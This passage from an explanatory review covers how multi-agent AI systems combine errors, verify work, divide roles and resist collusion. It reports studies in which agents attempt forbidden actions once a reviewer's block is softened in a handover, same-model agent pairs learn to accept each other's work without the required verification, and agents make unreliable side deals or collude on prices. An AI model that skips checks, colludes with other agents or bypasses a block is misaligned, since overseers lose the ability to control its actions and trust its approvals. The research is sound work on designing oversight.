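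Groups with elected leaders did best. Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised welfare by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% across several strong models, even though the leaders had no power to punish.

The researchers had given the four candidates different values, which ranged from altruistic to competitive in the most varied groups. Voters most often chose candidates who wanted to maximise the group's reward. So the elections may have helped mainly by giving the group several plans to choose from and a way to reject the selfish ones. A fixed leader with a good plan might have done nearly as well. Seyedin and colleagues' single-model groups lacked this range of candidates and never voted a manager out, which may be one reason elections helped them less.

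## When verification contains errors and when it adds failures

Several simulated governments had courts or audit offices to check the other agents' work, but they differed in too many other ways to show what the checking achieved. A simple probability calculation gives a first estimate of its effect.

### How errors add up

Suppose the publisher divides a technical manual among ten translator agents. Each gets its chapter wrong 5% of the time, and one wrong chapter makes the manual unusable. The chance that all ten chapters are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the manual is unusable about 40% of the time.

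The publisher then adds a checker that catches 75% of the wrong chapters and has them corrected. A chapter is now published wrong 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25% of the time, and the manual is faulty 1 − 0.9875¹⁰ = 12% of the time.

But if the checker runs on the same model as the translators, it might misread the same idioms. Suppose it can't detect half of the errors and catches 75% of the rest. It then catches only 37.5% overall, and the manual is faulty 27% of the time.

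Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives the general result as an error-amplification theorem. If n agents each fail with probability p, and a central checker catches a share d of their errors, then

A = [1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ] / p ≤ n(1 − d)

Here A is the whole job's failure rate divided by a single agent's. For the manual, A is 8.0 without a checker, 2.4 with the good checker and 5.4 with the half-blind one.

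A checker that catches 75% of errors is much less effective on a longer manual. With 100 chapters, the manual is still faulty 72% of the time. To get back to 12%, the publisher would need a checker that catches about 97.5% of errors.

The theorem assumes that the agents err independently, that one surviving error ruins the whole job, and that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. If the translators tend to make mistakes together, the manual is faulty less often. In the extreme case, either every chapter is wrong or none is, so the manual is faulty only 5% of the time, but when it is faulty, none of it is usable. Errors that the checker shares with the translators don't make faulty manuals rarer, because the checker misses them.

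The calculation also leaves out the good chapters that a checker wrongly rejects. These are the most direct way for verification to do harm.

### Two approvals or one

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. It compares a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", where any one decision-maker can approve it. If two independent reviewers each approve a project with probability p, the chance of acceptance is p² in a hierarchy and p(2 − p) in a polyarchy (*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, 1985).

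Suppose each of the publisher's reviewers approves 80% of good translations and 30% of bad ones. Suppose also that 90% of translations are good, that accepting a good one earns $10, and that accepting a bad one costs either $50 or $200. The last two columns give the average result per translation before paying the reviewers:

| | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | If a bad one costs $50 | If a bad one costs $200 |
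|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 100% | $4.00 | −$11.00 |
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | $5.70 | $1.20 |
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% | $5.31 | $3.96 |
| Either can approve | 96% | 51% | $6.09 | −$1.56 |

Requiring both reviewers to approve is best when bad translations are very costly. When a bad translation costs only $50, requiring both does worse than using a single reviewer because it rejects too many good translations. Adding a second reviewer can therefore make the group stricter or more lenient, depending on whether both or only one must approve.

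Longer chains of approval reject more good work. Five of these reviewers in a row, each passing 80% of good translations, would let only 33% through (0.8⁵). This may partly explain why Fei and colleagues' American workflow, which has five gates, scored poorly.

These figures also depend on the reviewers judging independently. If their decisions have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both approve is

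p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, requiring both approvals lets through 19.5% of bad translations, compared with 9% if their errors are independent. If the reviewers always agree, 30% get through, the same as with one reviewer, so the publisher pays for a second review that catches nothing more.

### Condorcet's argument for voting

A vote seems to offer a way around this choice between strict and lenient review. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions behind his jury theorem: the voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are right more often than not, and vote independently. With an odd number n of voters, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

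P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. As the number of voters grows, this approaches certainty. It also works in reverse, though. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

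Correlated errors weaken the argument. If the average correlation between voters' errors is ρ, then n voters carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand voters are worth only about ten. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of language models that judge other models' work.

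The source of the correlation matters as well as its size. Suppose 10% of the publisher's texts contain a misleading phrase, and each agent judges only 20% of those texts correctly but 90% of the others. A single agent is then right 83% of the time. A panel of nine is right 90% of the time, because voting removes nearly all the independent errors. A panel of a thousand does no better, because the majority still misjudges the texts with the misleading phrase.

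*Odds Law* proves in general that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the probability of a case in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If shared influences never push the voters below 50% accuracy, the majority still converges on the truth, only more slowly. High correlation between voters is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself prove that voting has stopped helping.

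### How often language models err together

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In one test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

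The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them.

The best single judge did about as well as the panel in that test and better in two others:

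| | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |

However, a builder doesn't always know in advance which judge will be best. Qwen3-32B was best on the first collection and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The average judge on the first collection scored 67.5%, so the panel still beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average. Weighting the votes more cleverly hardly helped, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

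Some of these "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. A model that sides with 45 people out of 100 isn't obviously wrong. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate test of choosing the better of two AI responses, so ambiguous sentences probably don't explain the whole result.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the majority vote missed an answer that at least one model had found on 14.1% of questions.

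How often models share wrong answers varies between tests. According to Kohli, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models, also found shared wrong answers that the models gave with high confidence, but there were only 12, too few to rule out chance.

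*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, similarly reports that when groups of models discussed a question, larger models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while smaller ones stayed more independent. Upgrading the models could therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder for another model to catch.

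A vote can still be useful when the voters share a model. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that ran on the same model but received different inputs to identify members of the public in recordings of city council meetings. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, better than any of them alone, and 24–30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it. For the publisher, this suggests giving a second reviewer different evidence, such as the client's glossary or a translation back into the original language. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) suggests another option, examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting votes.

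### A large test of team designs

The studies of voting mostly concern single answers. Agents that use tools over many steps can also pass errors on to one another, or waste their effort on coordination. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five designs for this kind of work:

- A single agent does everything.
- In the independent design, three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
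- In the centralised design, an orchestrator divides the job among three agents and checks their work.
- In the decentralised design, three agents debate and try to reach a consensus.
- The hybrid design has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to one another.

The latest version of the study, from April 2026, covers 260 combinations of design, model and task. Kim and colleagues tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, web research, office work, crafting items in *Minecraft*, fixing software and using a command line. The prompts, tools and computing budget were the same for each design.

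These are the results for four of the benchmarks. The team columns show the relative change from the single agent's success rate:

| | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Crafting | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The centralised design did better than the independent one on all four, which fits the idea that checking contains errors. But it did better than a single agent only in financial analysis, where the work divides naturally because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. Crafting an item, by contrast, means looking up a recipe, moving the ingredients and making the item, and splitting those steps among several agents mostly gives them more messages to write.

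All four team designs did somewhat worse than a single agent on the benchmark for fixing software, and the centralised design did 19% worse on the command-line benchmark.

### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The study's best-known numbers are its error-amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones. These can't be ratios of a team's failure rate to a single agent's. The single agent already fails 53.4% of the time on average, so no team could fail even twice as often.

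The latest version separates two measures. The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level": they estimate, from the tokens in the agents' working records, how much extra work comes from coordination failures. The task-level factor compares how often the team and the single agent fail, and Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. They also report the change in factual errors. With a single agent set to 1, the three measures look like this:

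| | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-level factor | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Failed tasks, from average success rates | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual errors | 1.05 | 0.77 (average of the three designs that check) |

The last row shows the study's 4.6% increase for independent agents and 22.7% reduction for the centralised, decentralised and hybrid designs. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are relatively easy to check.

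The measures are consistent with one another. A centralised team can show more problems in its working records than a single agent, which has nobody to coordinate with, and still produce fewer factual errors. It can also make fewer factual errors without completing more tasks, because it uses part of its budget for coordination. The average task-level factor was 1.01, but results varied widely between tasks. The centralised team failed 43% less often than a single agent in financial analysis and 66% more often in crafting.

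The trace-level factor for independent agents is still hard to interpret. These agents never communicate, and the study records no coordination failures for them. They also took only 58% more turns than a single agent. It's unclear how they could have 17 times as much extra work from coordination failures.

The factors also don't fit Banu's theorem, in which three agents can amplify errors at most threefold. Banu warns against dividing 17.2 by 4.4 and treating the result, 3.9, as the effect of a checker that catches about 74% of errors. Kim and colleagues also found that the trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for the other measures of coordination. The factual-error and task-failure figures are therefore better evidence of what checking does.

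### New errors that checking can add

The orchestrator reduced omissions of context more than numerical errors. Agents working alone left out relevant context in 16–25% of cases, and the centralised design brought this down to 8.3%. Its rate of numerical errors was 18.3%, compared with 21–24% for single agents.

But the teams also made mistakes that a single agent can't, such as misreading another agent's message or disagreeing about who should do what. The rate of these mistakes was 1.8% in the centralised design and 12.4% in the hybrid one, where agents answered to an orchestrator and also talked to one another. The hybrid design's rate of numerical errors, 26.4%, was also higher than the single agent's. It took about 44 turns per task, compared with 28 for the centralised design and 7 for a single agent, but completed no more tasks on average than either.

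Kim and colleagues conclude that teams bring little benefit, or do harm, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. On the two software benchmarks, this threshold matched the results in 15 of the 16 pairings of model and task. The conclusion fits the earlier argument that better models need less structure to correct their mistakes.

The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than the paper suggests. The term that measures whether extra agents help less when the single agent is strong has a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) of 0.004 in the basic analysis. This rises to 0.105 after adjusting for there being only six benchmarks. The result that still holds after this adjustment, that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better, is much less surprising.

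The consistency across companies is more useful for judging whether structure works regardless of the model. The centralised design greatly improved financial analysis with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, and every team design made crafting worse on average. Whether coordination helped seems to have depended on the task, while the model affected how much it helped.

Results on three newer models are less tidy. These are their success rates in web research, as percentages:

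| | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 35 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 36 | 48 |

Working independently hurt GPT-5.2 but seems to have slightly helped the Gemini models. The centralised design did best of these three with every model, although GPT-5.2's lead over the single agent was only 3 tasks in 100. In the main experiments, the study's formula correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations that weren't used to fit it, but for the newer models it always predicted the hybrid design, which was never the best.

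### When a check pays for itself

The most dependable check compares the work with something outside the agents. The publisher's software could confirm that every number in the original also appears in the translation, and it wouldn't share the translators' misreadings, whatever model they used. Marsden and colleagues' ledger similarly compared each action with the actual state of the settlement. The record used for comparison has to be reliable, unlike the label the guard relied on, which the agent could edit.

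Many errors have no such test, but outside evidence can still help. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six kinds of agent workflow running on three Qwen models. They compared runs with and without the errors to measure which agents passed them on and which corrected them, then used the results to predict how far errors would spread and to choose which agent to help. Giving that agent documents retrieved for the question raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. The comparison was with no retrieval, so the gain mostly shows the value of the documents and is weaker evidence that the method picked the right agent.

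If the check has to rely on an agent's judgement, that agent needs to be independent and competent. Choosing a different company's model may not make the check independent, since Kohli's seven model families together provided only about two independent votes. Mixing models can also lower the quality of the work. Kim and colleagues' mixed-model centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Most of these mixtures combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the result is limited evidence about mixing equally good ones. The publisher could test a checker directly by planting known errors in some chapters and counting how many it finds.

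Catching an error also helps little if nobody can fix it. Suppose the good checker still catches 75% of the wrong chapters, but the translators correct only half of those. The publisher then gets a correct manual 73% of the time. About 10% of manuals go out with an error, and the other 17% are stuck with a chapter that the checker won't approve. The reviewer that kept rejecting Kimi's plans is an extreme example. Stopping is better than sending out a dangerous mistake, but a group that often stops isn't stable either.

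Finally, the check has to cost less than the losses it prevents. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, treat the number of reviewers as a trade-off between the gains from more evaluation and its cost. If a faulty manual costs the publisher $1,000, the checker that catches 75% of errors saves an average of $283 per manual, and the half-blind checker saves $129. If checking costs $150 per manual, including the cost of redoing good chapters the checker wrongly rejects, only the better checker is worth having. Switching the translators to the checker's own model could therefore make the check cost more than it saves, even though the publisher's rules haven't changed.

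## Whether dividing roles prevents abuse and failure

The publisher could divide its work into roles for two reasons. One is specialisation, which gives each agent one type of task, with matching instructions and tools, in the hope that it does that task better. The other is separation of authority, which splits a power, such as spending money, so that several agents have to act together to use it.

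A group can have specialized roles without separation of power, and vice versa. If a publisher's legal translator and medical translator can each pay themselves from the shared budget, they are specialists, but neither checks the other's spending. Requiring two identical agents to sign every payment separates power without any specialization.

### What specialists add

Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) tested specialisation in *PublicAgent* by removing one role at a time. Their system answers questions about public data, such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults. One agent makes the question precise, another finds a dataset, an analyst writes and runs code, and a writer produces the report. An orchestrator passes the work between them and had to fill in for each specialist the researchers removed.

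They used 50 questions and five models. A language model then compared the full team's reports with the reduced team's on factual consistency, completeness, relevance and coherence. The table shows how often the full team won, as a percentage averaged over those four criteria:

| | No clarifier | No data finder | No analyst | No writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 98 | 99 | 91 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 96 | 96 | 95 | no result |
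| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 75 | 88 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 79 | 73 | 60 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67 | 85 | 71 | 55 |

Montazeri and colleagues conclude that specialisation has value "independent of model strength". Every figure in the table is above 50%, so each role seems to have helped every model for which there is a result. But the writer role barely helped GPT-4o Mini and nearly always helped GPT OSS 120B. The researchers also conclude that the choice of roles has to fit the model, and the table supports this conclusion at least as well as the first.

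They report that removing the data finder or the analyst caused complete failure in 243 to 280 "instances". Five models answering 50 questions give only 250 reports per missing role, so some reports must have been counted more than once. It would also be odd if nearly all of them had failed completely, because GPT-4o Mini's full team beat its team without the analyst on factual consistency only 42% of the time.

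Some of the benefit may come from tools rather than the division of labour. The analyst was the only specialist that needed to run code. If the orchestrator didn't inherit that ability, the reduced team couldn't calculate anything. The table also doesn't compare the team with a single agent that has all the tools. Kim and colleagues found that such an agent beat every team design at crafting items in *Minecraft*.

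### What gets lost in a handover

Specialists have to pass work to one another, and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a simple model of when this is worthwhile. An agent makes more mistakes as the record it has to read gets longer, which is the attention tax. A new agent that starts from a short summary avoids some of these mistakes, but the summary may leave out something it needs, and that loss is the handoff tax. The model measures both taxes on a logarithmic scale.

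Suppose a translator has an 80% chance of finishing a job correctly if it reads the whole project record, and a 75% chance if it reads only the summary. If a record as short as the summary contained everything the translator needed, its chance would be 90%. The summary therefore avoids an attention tax of ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12 but adds a handoff tax of ln(0.90/0.75) = 0.18, so the publisher would do better to let the translator read the whole record.

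*AgentAsk* (2025) sorted 824 errors at handovers between agents into four types. Corrupted intermediate results made up 36.8%, missing information 29.1% and ambiguous references 27.3%. Only 6.8% arose because the receiving agent was unsuited to the task, so choosing more suitable agents would not prevent most of these errors.

A handover can also undo a check. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a document can't go to an outside company because security approval is missing. The missing approval appears in the note to the next agent, but only as a formality. That agent acknowledges the problem and tries to send the document anyway.

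Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes with six model configurations, and the reviewer had correctly identified the problem in every episode. When the next agent received the finding directly, it never attempted the forbidden action. Describing the problem in the note as someone else's to resolve weakened the finding in 76.7% of cases, and the agent attempted the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened the finding more often (97.2%) but led to fewer forbidden attempts (31.9%).

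These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the handovers to put pressure on the reviewer's finding and set up the receiving agent not to treat a caveat alone as a reason to stop. The effect of repairing the notes is more informative. When the researchers added a full description of the block to 64 of the notes, including what was missing and who could approve it, forbidden attempts fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the agent to check its authorisation instead lowered the rate to 1.6%, but left the notes misleading for later readers.

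*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends handing work over in a fixed format, so that software can check whether anything is missing. For payments, the publisher could also have its software read the reviewer's decision directly, so that a rejection could not become a suggestion in a summary.

### When an extra agent weakens a check

*AuthorityLens* (Shaojin Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures how much separation a system has by finding the smallest groups of participants that can bring about a given outcome, meaning groups in which every member is needed. Such a group has one member if a bank's case handler can pay a customer alone, and two if a payment reviewer must also approve.

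An added agent therefore separates authority if the others now need its agreement, and replicates it if the new agent can do alone what another agent or group could already do.

Adding agents that can fill both roles can remove most of the protection that dividing the roles provides. Suppose the publisher's buyer and payer must both approve each payment, and each has an independent 5% chance of accepting a fraudulent invoice. The chance that both accept it is 0.25%. The publisher then adds a backup agent that can both choose contractors and pay them when the others are busy. If the backup is as careful as the others, it has a 5% chance of paying a fraudulent invoice that reaches it, twenty times the earlier risk. With three such backups, a fraudster who tries each in turn succeeds 14% of the time.

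Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real products. They examined 13 configurations of three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file or reading stored passwords. In the two Codex modes with approvals, 597 of the outcomes were possible, and 279 of those required a reviewer's agreement. In the "Full Access" mode, the main agent could bring about all 599 alone. The mode's main effect is therefore to remove a check from almost half of the outcomes, since it makes only two more possible.

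Helper agents often had the same authority as the main agent. This was true of the helpers that Codex created. OpenCode's helper for exploring code could by itself bring about all 537 outcomes available to the main agent, despite its narrow job title. In Gemini CLI's default mode, by contrast, adding a model as a reviewer raised the average number of participants needed from 1.86 to 2.84.

These counts describe what the software permits, so they should stay the same if a different model drives the agents. But the protection that comes from dividing roles depends on the model. *AuthorityLens* counts each reviewer as a full participant even if it approves everything. Chen and colleagues also note that people accept most of the permission requests they see.

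### When a side deal pays

Requiring two agents to act together helps little if they cooperate against the owner. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied this problem in human organisations where an owner relies on a supervisor to watch a worker. If the worker gains from the supervisor's silence, the worker can share that gain with the supervisor. Tirole argued that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervision and communication. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add that the supervisor can either misreport findings or accept a payment to stop looking.

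Suppose a contractor delivers a bad translation and wants the publisher's reviewer to approve it. A simple condition for a deal that benefits both is

s(G − pF₁) > R + pF₂

G is the contractor's gain from approval, and R is the bonus the reviewer would earn by reporting the fault. The publisher discovers the deal with probability p and then fines the contractor F₁ and the reviewer F₂. The reviewer receives a share s of a bribe's value, where s is below 1 if hidden payments are awkward or promises are unreliable.

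If G is $100, R is $30, p is 20%, both fines are $100 and s is 1, the contractor can offer up to $80 and the reviewer will accept anything above $50. The publisher can stop the deal by raising the bonus above $60 or the chance of discovery above 35%. It could also obstruct payments between the two so that less than 62.5% of their value gets through.

Another option is to add a second reviewer who also sees the fault and can report it. If each reviewer has a $30 bonus at stake, the contractor has to pay at least $100 to silence both, which is more than the $80 it can afford. But if the publisher splits the original bonus into two of $15, each reviewer will settle for $35, and the contractor can afford the $70 total.

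*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows formally that dividing tasks and information among several self-interested regulators can limit each one's discretion, and that competition between them can make collusion easier to prevent. The result depends on the regulators making "safe" offers, which the other side would accept whatever its private circumstances.

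Splitting supervision over time can also help. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) found that using different monitors before and after an accident makes an investigation more likely and helps prevent capture. In the publisher's case, the agent that approved a translation shouldn't be the one that investigates the client's complaint about it.

### When every role runs on the same model

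The condition for a side deal assumes that the two agents have separate interests and need a payment to cooperate. Two copies of one model may not need a payment, because they can have the same blind spots and reach the same view about when a rule is worth following.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had two agents on the same model check each other's work. Under the rules, they could accept work only after reading the complete log of how the other agent had done it. The logs were far too long to send, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. But the agents earned 10 points for each verdict that matched the actual quality of the work, so they usually scored better by accepting. Many pairs learned to accept each other's work without the logs. Cahyono calls this collusion, though it also resembles two employees working around an unworkable rule.

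He saved 15 such histories for each of three models, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and then changed the conditions. Even after being told that the rewards had ended, the pairs accepted each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes respectively. A penalty of 10 points for each unverified acceptance made no significant difference either, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The penalty only cancelled the reward for a correct acceptance, so the agents had little reason to prefer rejecting.

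Replacing one agent with a fresh copy helped only briefly if the rewards continued. The newcomer always began by following the rule, but mutual acceptance returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model from its partner, so the publisher can't count on swapping in a different model to restore a check that the partner has learned to skip.

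Fixing the rule worked much better. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, the agents that had been accepting unverified work approved only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces.

Differences between agents can still matter in other settings. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that identical, patient pricing agents kept prices above the competitive level, and that mixing different types of agent weakened this effect. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it, because the smaller agent could follow the larger one's price.

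### Managers, salaries and elections

Seyedin and colleagues designed a game of shared contributions that gives some evidence on how agents use unequal roles. The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. The manager saw what each agent contributed, while the workers saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from another agent, and each token spent on rewards gave an agent 3. The tokens came out of the manager's own earnings, so enforcement was worthwhile only if the manager expected some later benefit.

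In one experiment, the elected manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round. The table shows the number of private deal offers per 100 turns, where a turn is one agent playing one round:

| | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The increase makes sense, because a salary gives agents more to gain from winning the job. But not every deal offer was corrupt. One Claude agent asked for a vote and promised to reward agents that cooperated, which is an ordinary campaign promise. The researchers hadn't checked their message categories against human judgement. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could follow to the end. Promises this unreliable would make s very low in the side-deal condition.

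Seyedin and colleagues also report that agents cheat when nobody is watching, but the manager could see every contribution throughout. The experiment varied who could see the punishments. In one condition everyone saw them, in another only the punished agent did, and in a third that agent lost tokens without learning who was responsible or why. The researchers counted how often agents contributed an amount clearly different from what they had promised.

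When punishments were anonymous instead of public, the rate of broken promises rose from 0% to 2.0% with Claude, to 2.4% with GPT-4o and to 4.3% with Grok. It stayed at zero with DeepSeek and at about 21% with Qwen. With Gemini, it was 4.2% when punishments were public, 11.3% when only the punished agent saw them and 7.3% when they were anonymous. Most of these changes are small, and the study doesn't estimate how much its few runs varied. The results modestly support making a manager's decisions public, but Qwen's record suggests that publicity won't work with every model.

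Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model kept their manager in all 27 elections. Mixed groups changed theirs in 4 of 48, with the job passing between Claude and Grok agents. The candidate with the most votes won, and managers could vote for themselves. In a group of five, a manager could keep the job with one other vote if the remaining three agents each voted for someone different. A run-off between the top two candidates would make that harder.

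The four changes of manager are weak evidence for the researchers' view that good governance needs a mix of models. If managers in both types of group were equally likely to lose, all four changes would fall in the mixed groups about 16% of the time. Keeping a manager also isn't necessarily a failure, since cooperation in the mixed groups was at least 99%. A better test would be to put a bad manager in charge and see whether the voters remove it.

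Another experiment gives better evidence for mixing models, although each pairing had only two runs. A permanent manager running on one model supervised four workers running on another. The manager's model seems to matter a good deal, but Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the workers' model determines cooperation and the manager's does not. Qwen workers cooperated 91–95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managers, compared with 56–76% in groups where Qwen filled every role. Claude workers always cooperated, but they gave an average of 10 tokens under a Qwen manager and 19.9 under a Grok manager.

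### A legislature, an executive and a judiciary for agents

Some designers want to separate powers in an agent society, as constitutions do in a state. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to systems in which the same agent plans its work, carries it out and judges the result. He argues that these powers should be separated, and that better alignment of individual models won't be enough.

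Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, turn this into a design for agents with different owners:

| Branch | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Agents | Divides goals into tasks and sets budgets, deadlines and quality standards |
| Executive | Software | Assigns tasks, records the work, checks it and pays for it |
| Judiciary | Humans | Freezes suspicious work, changes the constitution and penalises owners |

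The agents' laws are smart contracts, programs that run on a shared public ledger. A proposal needs five sponsors and a vote with at least 60% turnout, in which agents rank all the options. Software checks the winning option against a constitution that only humans can change. A clerk agent then uses a template to turn the winning option into a contract, and another check confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.

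Agents bid for the resulting tasks, and by default the software weights quality at 60% and price at 40%. Each agent's owner pays a deposit and can lose it after a breach. Like any sanction, this deters breaches only if detection is likely enough.

Ruan's broader proposal also has three branches, but the work runs inside secure hardware. The result has to pass an independent check before release, and disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that operates through a blockchain. His case study describes how the design would handle an international financial settlement, but doesn't report a trial.

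*AgentCity* has no main results yet either. Ruan and Zhang set out 23 hypotheses for the main experiment and planned 40 runs with 200 agents and 200 rounds each, plus further runs with 50 to 1,000 agents. They describe these experiments as in progress and have so far reported only pilots with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the set-up was feasible.

The main experiment will compare four societies: one with no rules, one with rules in prompts, one with contracts that agents legislate, and one that adds financial incentives and simulated human judges. The step from prompts to contracts changes both who makes the rules and how the system enforces them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. None of the four societies gives all three powers to a single body while keeping the same contracts and incentives, so even a very good result for the full system wouldn't show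 that separating the powers helped.

The plan would also provide little evidence on whether the design works regardless of the model, since it uses one main model and repeats only part of the experiment with another. The designers also assume that the four clerk agents, which register members, run debates, supply evidence and write the contracts, are trustworthy. Before running hundreds of agents, they could use the *AuthorityLens* method to list what each clerk could do without anyone else's agreement.

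## Whether rules need enforcement to work

Writing a rule into a prompt takes almost no effort, but enforcing it requires a monitor, a schedule of penalties and a way to handle mistakes. A builder therefore has good reason to ask whether the rule would work without enforcement. Economists began testing this on people decades ago.

### Promises and punishments in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) concluded that groups can govern themselves without an outside authority to enforce their commitments to restraint. In their experiments, people shared a resource that they could exhaust. Some groups could talk and make agreements, others could only sanction one another, and others could talk once and then sanction repeatedly.

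In those experiments, the same people met round after round, so punishing a cheat could benefit the punisher later. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, removed that motive. Groups of four people received 20 tokens each per round and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. For ten rounds, members could also pay to punish one another after seeing the contributions. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%, and the first point cost the punisher one token.

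If all four members contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens. A member who contributes nothing while the others give everything earns 44. But if each of the other three then assigns the free rider one point, the free rider keeps 30.8, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing.

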